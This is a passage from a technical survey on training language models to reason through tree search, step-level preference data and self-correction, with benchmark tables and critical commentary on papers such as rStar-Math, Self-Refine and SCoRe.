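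Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues ran two rounds with three small models and compared the method with ReST-EM, which uses no tree, and Self-Rewarding, in which the policy model judges its own solutions. The table shows accuracy in per cent without worked examples in the prompt. The average covers MATH, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and CEval-Hard, a set of difficult Chinese exam questions.

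| Model and test | Before training | ReST-EM | Self-Rewarding | ReST-MCTS* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B, average | 24.8 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MATH | 20.8 | 33.5 | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B, average | 22.3 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 29.3 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| SciGLM-6B, average | 33.6 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 35.9 |
| SciGLM-6B, MATH | 25.2 | 25.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

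ReST-MCTS* has the best average for every model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The untrained LLaMA model averaged 28.99% with a few worked examples in its prompt and 29.02% after two rounds of training, so much of the average gain may come from learning how to present an answer. On MATH, the trained model scored 34.3%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model with examples, but it led the other two training methods by less than one percentage point.

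Two of the three models got worse on MATH, although most of the training questions were mathematical. Mistral rose to 31.1% after the first round and then fell to 24.4%. Its average still improved because its score on CEval-Hard rose from 9.9% to 26.3%. Those questions have four options, so the final score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The initial score was probably lower because the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

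All three methods lowered Mistral's MATH score. Each method started every round of training from the previous round's model, which may be part of the problem, since Havrilla and colleagues had found it crucial to restart from the original model. The experiment also doesn't show whether search or revision produces better data, because neither of the methods compared with ReST-MCTS* uses revision.

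The results at test time are more convincing. In a comparison that controlled for the number of tokens, search with the retrained value model reached 48.5% on MATH, while self-consistency reached 42.5%. Search with the first version of the value model had not consistently beaten self-consistency.

### Steps that run as code

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar loop on a much larger scale. They collected 747,000 problems with known answers, mostly from public datasets, and used GPT-4 to write additional competition problems. Their main policy model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

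Each step in rStar-Math is a piece of Python code with the reasoning written as a comment. The pipeline runs the new code with the code from all earlier steps and discards the step if it fails. This catches undefined variables and badly formed equations, and Python does the arithmetic. It doesn't catch faulty reasoning, such as the line `3 * 7` in the kennel problem, which runs without error.

One of Guan and colleagues' own examples shows this limit. The problem is to prove that, if p is prime and pt + a is a perfect square for some t, then p divides a^((p−1)/2) − 1. Almost all of the argument is in comments, and the program then prints that the statement is true. They present this as a correct proof, but it overlooks the case where p divides a, and the statement is false as written. With p = 3, a = 3 and t = 2, pt + a is 9, a perfect square, but a^((p−1)/2) − 1 is 2, which 3 doesn't divide.

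As in other versions of MCTS, a step's Q is the average result of the attempts that pass through it. Here a right final answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so a step with six successes in eight attempts has Q = (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. In later rounds a reward model supplies a starting estimate, but the answer check still scores the final nodes. For each problem, the researchers fine-tune on the two correct solutions with the highest average Q. This favours solutions whose steps usually led to success and should remove some that reached the right answer by luck.

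### A reward model trained on comparisons

Guan and colleagues did not trust the exact Q values. A few more attempts could easily change a 0.6 to a 0.7, and even human experts struggle to rank several correct steps by quality. But a step with a very high Q is probably better than one with a very low Q. They therefore trained a process preference model (PPM), a PRM that learns from comparisons between steps.

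At each point in the tree, they take the two candidates with the highest Q and the two with the lowest. The first two must lead to a right answer and the others to a wrong one. This makes four pairs, each with the same earlier steps. For the final step they compare whole solutions, because attempts with identical reasoning rarely end in different answers. The loss averages this quantity over the pairs:

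$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here r is the PPM's score, x is the problem, y⁺ and y⁻ are the partial solutions ending in the better and worse step, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between their scores into a probability. Training depends only on this difference, so the PPM doesn't have to reproduce a noisy Q.

To test this choice, the researchers trained another PRM to predict Q directly, then used it and the PPM separately to guide MCTS with the same policy model. The PPM was slightly better on all seven benchmarks. It scored 89.4% to the other PRM's 88.2% on MATH500, and 50.0% to 46.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) choosing among full solutions scored 82.6% on MATH500 and 26.7% on AIME 2024, though part of that gap may come from using best-of-N instead of MCTS.

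### Four rounds of joint retraining

In rStar-Math, the policy model and the reward model both improve over the rounds. The search trees from each round provide training data for both models, and the newly trained models build the next trees. This helps with the problem, described earlier, of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes.

In the first round, the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct wrote the solutions because the small model was too weak to start on its own. It made only eight attempts per problem, so the values were unreliable and the first PPM was poor. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model took over in the second round and made 16 attempts per problem. The researchers used the resulting search trees to train the first reliable PPM, which guided the search in the third round. In the fourth round, they gave unsolved problems 64 more attempts and,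 if necessary, 128.

The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% in the first round to 67%, 78% and 90% in the next three. For Olympiad-level problems, it rose from 21% to 81%. Some of the last increase came from making more attempts, so it doesn't measure how much the models improved.

Guan and colleagues stopped there because the remaining problems looked defective. They examined 20 unsolved problems by hand, and 19 had a wrong answer on record. An answer check rejects correct solutions to such problems and accepts any faulty solution that matches the wrong answer. More attempts make such a match more likely. As a precaution, the researchers removed problems written by GPT-4 from the training set if fewer than half of the solutions matched the recorded answer.

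Only the later rounds work without distillation from stronger models, although the paper describes the method as a whole this way. The first policy model learned from solutions by a model more than 30 times its size, and GPT-4 supplied some of the problems and their answers. The first round also used the most computation, taking 80 H100 processors about two weeks. The second and third each took 60 smaller A100 processors three days, and the fourth took a week.

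### The policy alone and the policy with search

The paper's main result is a rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, measured on the 500 problems of MATH500. This gain comes from both better training and a large search at test time. Guan and colleagues also report the fine-tuned policy's accuracy when it answers each problem once, so the effects of training and search can be separated. In this table, search means choosing among 8 solutions on MATH500 and 16 on AIME 2024.

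| Round | MATH500, policy alone (%) | MATH500, with search (%) | AIME 2024, policy alone (%) | AIME 2024, with search (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.8 | – | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

With 64 solutions per problem, the final system reached 90.0% and 53.3%. Fine-tuning accounts for 19.6 points of the 31.2-point rise on MATH500, and search at test time accounts for the other 11.6. More than half of the fine-tuning gain came from the first round, which used the large model's solutions. The next three rounds, in which the small model generated its own training data, added 8.8 points.

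On AIME, by contrast, fine-tuning raised the number of problems the policy solved from 0 to 8 out of 30, and search raised it to 16. That search takes a lot of compute, because each AIME solution required an average of about 15,700 generated tokens, or about a million for 64 solutions.

On its own, the final rStar-Math policy model is good but not outstanding. It answers 78.4% of MATH500 problems correctly in one attempt, compared with 82.6% for Qwen's official instruction-tuned version of the same model. It does better than Qwen's version on AIME (26.7% against 6.0%) and on Olympiad problems (47.1% against 41.6%). On the easier GSM8K, it scores 89.7%, slightly below the 91.6% that the base model scored before fine-tuning.

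Much of the improvement with search came from the reward model. When Guan and colleagues paired the first round's policy with each PPM in turn, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 75.2% to 84.1%, 85.2% and 87.0%. Keeping the final PPM but switching to the final policy raised accuracy only to 89.4%. The last three rounds of policy training thus added 8.8 points when the model answered once, but only 2.4 points when the final PPM guided a search.

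The results for other models support this. The researchers fine-tuned three more models on the solutions from the fourth round and used the same final PPM.

| Model | Before training (%) | Fine-tuned policy alone (%) | With search, 64 solutions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi3-mini, 3.8B | 41.4 | 68.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.2 | 74.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 53.4 | 73.8 | 88.6 |
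| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 78.4 | 90.0 |

Without search, the policies differ by up to 10.4 points on MATH500, but search narrows the gap to 3.6. Accuracy with search is a poor measure of training data quality because a strong reward model can hide most of the difference between a good fine-tuned policy and a mediocre one.

### Whether the search made the data better

A more direct test is to fine-tune the same model on different datasets and have it answer without search, as Guan and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The datasets in the last three rows have two correct solutions per problem, all generated by the same policy model.

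| Training data | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Olympiad problems (%) | College mathematics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath, by GPT models | 55.2 | 3.3 | 19.1 | 39.2 |
| NuminaMath-CoT, by GPT-4 | 69.6 | 10.0 | 37.2 | 43.4 |
| Random correct samples | 72.4 | 10.0 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| Correct samples ranked by an ORM | 73.4 | 13.3 | 44.7 | 50.8 |
| Solutions from the search | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.1 | 52.5 |

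For the ORM row, the researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem and kept the two best correct ones. The search data gave a further 5.0 points on MATH500 and 2.4 on Olympiad problems. The fine-tuned models use no search when they answer, so this is good evidence that search can produce better training data than sampling and ranking whole solutions.

The reason for the advantage is less clear. Guan and colleagues attribute it to denser checking of the steps. But the search also made many more attempts at hard problems. Tong and colleagues had found that additional solutions to hard problems improve training even when an answer check is the only filter. Some of those problems probably had no correct solution among the 32 ordinary samples. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same computation and the same set of solved problems.

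### Preference pairs from sibling steps

In rStar-Math, pairs of steps train only the reward model, but such pairs can also train the policy model through direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) did this without a trained reward model or known answers. It used a tree of thoughts, a search in which the language model both proposes and judges the steps.

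At each step the model writes ten continuations and labels each one "likely" or "impossible" to help, with a short justification. The search keeps the best five and continues until it has full solutions. Every step on a selected path then becomes a preferred step, and the siblings that are not on a selected path become rejected ones. If s is the problem with the steps so far, z⁺ the preferred next step and z⁻ a rejected one, the DPO loss is

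$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^{+}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^{+}\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^{-}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^{-}\mid s)}\right)$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is its frozen copy and β controls how close the two stay.

The obvious alternative is to compare whole solutions, but solutions from one tree often begin the same way. If both begin with p and then continue with a or b, the difference between their log-probabilities is

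$$\big[\log\pi(p)+\log\pi(a\mid p)\big]-\big[\log\pi(p)+\log\pi(b\mid p)\big]=\log\pi(a\mid p)-\log\pi(b\mid p)$$

The shared beginning cancels, so the model learns nothing from it. In the kennel example, comparing the path to 147 with the path to 126 doesn't make 3 × 5 = 15 any more likely. Step-level pairs compare that step with the other first steps. On one question-answering dataset, where the shared part was 28% of the length, accuracy was 4.6% lower with whole-solution pairs than with step-level pairs. Whole-solution pairs did worse even than ordinary fine-tuning on the selected paths.

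The next table gives average accuracy over seven datasets of question answering, fact checking and simple arithmetic. The first two result columns are for models that answer without search.

| Model | Fine-tuned on selected paths (%) | Trained on step pairs (%) | Untrained, with tree search (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 47.8 |

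For all three models, training on pairs of selected and rejected steps worked better than fine-tuning on only the selected paths from the same trees. So the rejected steps contain useful information that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. The models trained on pairs also performed about as well as the tree search and answered more than 50 times as fast on average. The benefit depended on having enough data, and in one test, training on fewer than 80 questions made the model worse than it was before.

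This way of forming pairs can also reject good steps. After 3 × 5 = 15, the model might correctly continue with either 2 × 3 = 6 or 15 × 7 = 105, the Shepherds' food for a week. If only the first is on the selected path, the second becomes a rejected step. rStar-Math avoids most such cases by rejecting only steps that lead to a wrong answer, but this requires known answers. Without them, the policy model also learns from its own mistaken judgements. None of the seven datasets contains competition mathematics, where those judgements would probably be less reliable.

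Other methods change how the tree is built or how much of it the training uses. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a loop that collects step-level pairs with MCTS, trains the policy on them with DPO, and builds the next trees with the updated policy. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) point out in *TPO* that pairs reduce the tree to two-way choices, even when it contains several solutions ranked from best to worst. Their method learns from the whole ranking and adjusts the reward for each step so that the steps that distinguish good solutions from bad ones count for more.

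### Pairs in which both answers are right

*Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (Jiao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gets similar data without building a tree. The method samples ten full solutions per question, runs rollouts from points within some of them, and trains a PRM to predict how many rollouts succeed. For logic questions, rollouts on 10% of the training set were enough to train the PRM, which then scored solutions to the rest.

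The score of a full solution is a product over its steps:

$$r(\tau)=\prod_{t}P(\text{at least } C \text{ completions from step } t \text{ succeed})$$

The researchers set C to 2 for logic and 3 for mathematics, so a single lucky completion doesn't make a step look good. They then form two sets of pairs. The first matches a solution with the right answer to one with a wrong answer, as in ordinary DPO. In the second, both solutions have the right answer, but their scores differ by more than a fixed margin. For example, a four-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at each step scores 0.81, while a six-step solution with one step at 0.4 and five at 0.9 scores 0.24. With a margin of 0.5, the first is preferred and the second rejected. The second set makes it possible to train against false positives, which an answer check alone can't do.

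Jiao and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on LogiQA-v2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The model had first learned from solutions by a larger Llama model and scored 45.5%. Further training gave these results:

| Training method | LogiQA-v2 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 47.8 |
| The same, keeping the three best by PRM score | 48.1 |
| DPO on right and wrong answers | 53.1 |
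| DPO with the additional right–right pairs | 55.5 |

Using the PRM to filter correct solutions for fine-tuning made almost no difference, as Hosseini and colleagues had found with their verifier. Most of the gain came from including wrong solutions in training. The PRM's additional pairs added another 2.4 points, but that estimate is uncertain because ordinary DPO scored 54.4% in a separate comparison of margins, which would reduce the gain to 1.1 points. The result also depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.7 the score was 54.3%, no better than ordinary DPO, and with 0.3 it fell to 50.4%, presumably because many of the extra pairs were wrong.

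The additional pairs may have improved the reasoning more than the accuracy. GPT-4 compared solutions from the two DPO models on 261 questions that both answered correctly, and preferred those from the model with the additional pairs 68% of the time. It judged their reasoning more sound on 53% of the questions and more concise on nearly 60%. Some of the conciseness probably comes from the scoring formula, since a product of step scores favours short solutions.

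In mathematics the benefit was small. Gemma-2B scored 52.8% on GSM8K, up from 50.6% with ordinary DPO, but its MATH accuracy fell from 16.0% to 15.7%. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak on MATH for its completions to give reliable labels. With the stronger DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH accuracy rose from 46.3% to 46.8%, while GSM8K accuracy stayed about the same.

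## Revision with the model's own feedback

Self-refinement needs only the policy model, whereas search also needs a judge to score solutions. This makes self-refinement easy to set up, but the model has to find its own mistakes.

### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the loop. The method needs no training and uses one model with three prompts, each containing a few worked examples.

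1. Draft: the model answers the question.
2. Critique: the model reads its answer and writes feedback. The examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a specific fault and proposes a concrete change.
3. Rewrite: the model reads the question, its earlier answers and the feedback on them, then writes a new answer.
4. Stop: the second and third steps repeat until the feedback signals that no change is needed or the loop reaches its limit, here four rounds. The last answer is the result.

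Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks. The table shows percentage scores for four of them before and after revision. The dialogue score is how often people preferred the response. In constrained generation, the model must write a text that uses 20 to 30 given words, and the score is the share of those words it used.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue responses | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
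| Constrained generation | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Performance on mathematics hardly improved, mainly because the feedback was poor. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions from the mathematics and programming tasks. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misidentified the error's location in 33%. The model failed to carry out good feedback in only 6%.

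Some of the gains on other tasks came from the wording of the prompts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the first prompt for constrained generation did not clearly require all the given words, while the feedback prompt required the model to identify any that were missing. With the original prompts, revision raised the score of the ChatGPT version they tested from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

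### Fixing and breaking

Let the fix rate f be the share of wrong solutions that a round of revision makes right, and the break rate b the share of right solutions that it makes wrong. If a_t is the accuracy after t rounds, then

$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1-b) + (1-a_t)f$$

The accuracy stops changing when the two effects balance, at

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Suppose 60% of the first drafts are right, and each round of revision breaks a fraction b = 0.10 of the right solutions. If each round also fixes a fraction f = 0.15 of the wrong ones, it breaks 6% of all solutions and fixes another 6%, so accuracy stays at 60%. With f = 0.30, accuracy rises to 66%, 69.6% and 71.8% in the first three rounds and approaches 75%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the same kind of curve, in which the distance to the final accuracy shrinks by a constant factor each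 round. With f = 0.30, that factor is 1 − f − b, or 0.6.

A round of revision raises accuracy only if f/b, the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before the round. The fix rate has to be more than 1.5 times the break rate at 60% accuracy and more than nine times at 90%, so a few false alarms do more harm when the first drafts are better.

Real rates don't stay constant, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose that half of 40 wrong solutions are fixable, that each round fixes 60% of the fixable ones that remain, and that revision breaks no correct solutions. The first round fixes 12 of the 40, a rate of 0.30. Only 8 of the remaining 28 are fixable, so the rate falls to 0.17 in the second round. The formula would therefore overestimate the benefit of further rounds. The rates also depend on the prompt, and they don't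 account for the compute each round uses, which could have gone to a fresh attempt instead.

In data collection, the loop can stop as soon as a solution passes the answer check, so the break rate doesn't matter. The share of problems solved after t rounds is

$$1-(1-a_0)(1-f)^t$$

With f = 0.15, this rises from 60% to 66% and then to 71%. Whether the increase is worth the computation depends on how often a fresh attempt would have solved the same problems.

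### With and without the right answer

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of a loop in which a model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop once it was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

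| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping at the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

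Revision never helped when the model didn't have access to the right answer. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA. But Llama-2-70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K, a drop far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 75% of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. In one example, it correctly calculated that a man would spend $75 on yogurt, but when asked to find problems with that answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed the answer to a wrong one.

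Asking a model to find problems suggests that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts. No prompt improved accuracy. With the best neutral one, which asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, GSM8K accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 91.5% for the first answers.

The last column of the table resembles data collection with an answer check, but it doesn't indicate accuracy at test time. GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of the GSM8K problems it first got wrong. Fresh attempts would also have solved some of these, so the critique may not account for the whole gain. The CommonsenseQA result is even less impressive than it looks, because each question has only five options. A model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half its errors in two rounds, reaching about 88%. Training data collected this way would include many false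 positives.

Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a problem, read one another's answers and answer again. They compared a debate among three copies of ChatGPT with a majority vote (self-consistency) on GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per problem | Debate (%) | Self-consistency (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
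| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Earlier work had compared a debate among three copies of a model with a vote over three answers, although the debate generates more responses. The vote did better when both methods generated the same number of responses, and a second round of debate did not improve the results.

### Evidence from later models

These results describe models from 2023, and later models do somewhat better. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 logic puzzles, in which the model works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person likes. GPT-4o solved 31.7% at first and 33.0% after checking its answer once, but a second check undid most of that gain, lowering the figure to 32.1%. A majority vote over 32 answers reached 38.0%, though it took much more compute.

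When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o whether its answer was right, it reached only 34.8% accuracy. This means it fixed about 5% of its wrong answers even after being told they were wrong, so better error detection alone would not have helped much. In the earlier result on GSM8K, identifying wrong answers led to many more repairs. The puzzles are harder, and a model that can't solve one from scratch may also be unable to repair its attempt.

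Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 methods of self-correction on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. These are average accuracies over several models for methods that use no outside tools:

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 86.5 | 75.1 |
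| Prompt to reason step by step | 92.0 | 72.6 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2 | 79.3 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 74.9 |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 65.0 |

In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. RCI, whose prompts Huang and colleagues had mostly used on GSM8K, again made almost no difference here. Self-Refine gained 6.7 points on MATH, evidence that newer models can sometimes improve their mathematics by revising it. On GSM8K, however, asking for a single answer with step-by-step reasoning helped just as much as revision.

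The individual figures are not very stable. Reflexion lost 10 points on MATH in this comparison but gained 4 in a separate test on 150 problems. The largest gain in the benchmark was on the science questions of GPQA, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of this gain probably comes from getting the models to state a valid answer. The baselines also did not include self-consistency, and a majority vote over sampled answers might have achieved the same gains with the same compute.

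Tie and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones, which they describe as effective correction. The benefit depends on the starting accuracy, so the next table combines these rates with Claude's accuracy under the plain prompt to estimate the effect of one round. AQUA is a set of mathematics questions.

| Dataset | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Estimated accuracy after (%) |
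| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 8.1 | 32.3 | 51.1 |
| AQUA | 36.0 | 8.0 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| HotpotQA | 52.1 | 6.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 |

The rates are similar on all three datasets, yet the estimate shows a large gain only on GPQA, where most first answers were wrong.

Models trained to reason at length often reconsider their work without a separate prompt. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models and found that over 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. An explicit cue can still help. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the rewriting prompt instructs the model to fix any errors identified in the critique but to keep its original logic if there were none, which should make the model less likely to break correct answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026),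 adding a cue to reconsider raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, with many more repairs than new errors, but raised accuracy on crosswords by only half a point.

### RISE: training on the model's own mistakes

Since prompts alone give mixed results, several groups have trained models to revise. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, developed a method called RISE, which works as follows:

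1. The model attempts a training problem several times in a row. After each attempt, a fixed prompt says that the answer is wrong and asks for a correction.
2. After each attempt, the method adds a better next answer. This comes either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 new samples by the model itself.
3. The model trains on the improved answers, with its own earlier attempts as context. Right answers get more weight than wrong ones, relative to the average for that problem. Without this adjustment, training favoured easy problems.
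4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the next round of training starts again from the base model with all the data so far.

The training examples therefore show how to correct mistakes that this model makes. At test time, the model gives five answers in sequence, whether or not the early ones are right, and the most common answer is taken as final. The fair comparison is a vote over five separate first attempts. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

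| Model | Source of better answers | First attempt | Vote over five separate attempts | Vote over five successive attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, two rounds | Stronger model | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B, one round | Stronger model | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B, one round | Itself | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, one round | Itself | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

Revising beat separate attempts when the answers came from a stronger model, but separate attempts were clearly better when the model used its own answers. Qu and colleagues ran only one round with the model's own answers. They expect that more rounds would help, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

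The own-answer version did improve Llama-3-8B's first attempts, from 45.3% to 65.6%, so its training data was useful by this measure. The revision format may not be responsible, because the best of 16 samples would also have been good data for ordinary fine-tuning. The results for Llama-2-7B are better evidence for the format. Ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger model's correct answers, without the failed attempts, gave 27.4% on the first attempt and 34.0% after five. One round of RISE gave 35.6% and 50.7%, though that model had also first been fine-tuned on a stronger model's multi-turn examples.

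### Why filtered corrections were not enough

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to learn revision without help from a stronger one. They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own corrected solutions to MATH problems, in two ways. The first, based on STaR, kept only the sequences in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second joined a wrong solution to a separately sampled right solution for the same problem. Snell and colleagues trained a revision model on similar sequences.

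The next table gives results on MATH500, all as percentages. The fix rate is the share of wrong first attempts that revision corrected, and the break rate is the share of right first attempts that it made wrong. The last row is SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues eventually developed.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
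| None, with Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Successful corrections and right–right sequences | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Training on successful corrections taught the model to change its answers but not when to change them, which makes sense because every first attempt in those data was wrong. Adding sequences with two right answers lowered the break rate but also the fix rate. With the pairs, the model stopped changing its answers altogether.

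Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift. The training data contain the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model makes different ones. As training on pairs continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes and worse at correcting its own. An experiment with programs showed the same problem. Training on pairs raised the success rate at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as much as SCoRe did. But on another test, revising its own programs lowered that model's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

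Kumar and colleagues call the other cause behaviour collapse. A model can do well on the training problems by learning to revise, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Both work equally well there, but the second is easier to learn. Training on fresh mistakes solves the distribution shift but not the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved, but the difference between them did not grow.

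### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe also uses reinforcement learning. The current model writes both attempts, and the reward comes from checking the answers. Two changes discourage the collapse.

In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward. A strong penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model has to learn to produce a better second answer after a typical first one instead of improving the first.

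In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second attempt also gets a bonus for progress:

$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two attempts and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the second attempt's total reward is:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 2 = 3 |
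| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The model receives some reward for repeating a right answer, more for correcting a wrong one, and a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In principle, the bonus could encourage deliberately bad first attempts, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. This did not happen in practice, as first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

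The second attempt was right 64.4% of the time, 4.4 points more than the first. On 500 problems, SCoRe fixed 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right ones to wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this the first significantly positive result for a model revising without outside feedback. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second.

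However, much of the improvement on MATH500 did not come from revision. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8%, so SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better and took twice as many answers. Comparing votes that use the same number of answers is a fairer test of the revision skill. A vote over 32 separate solutions gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while a vote using 16 solutions with one revision each gained 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one revision, so later rounds may help less.

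### ReVISE: deciding whether to revise

SCoRe's model always writes a second answer, even if it only repeats the first. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReVISE*, trained models to decide first whether a revision is needed. After each solution the model writes one of two markers, one that ends the answer and one that starts a revision. Training uses DPO, combined with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred text, and has two stages:

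1. The model learns to judge. After a right solution, the end marker is the preferred continuation and the revision marker the rejected one. After a wrong solution, the preference is reversed.
2. The model learns to correct. After a wrong solution, the preferred continuation is now the revision marker followed by a right solution, and the rejected one is the end marker. Right solutions keep the pairs from the first stage.

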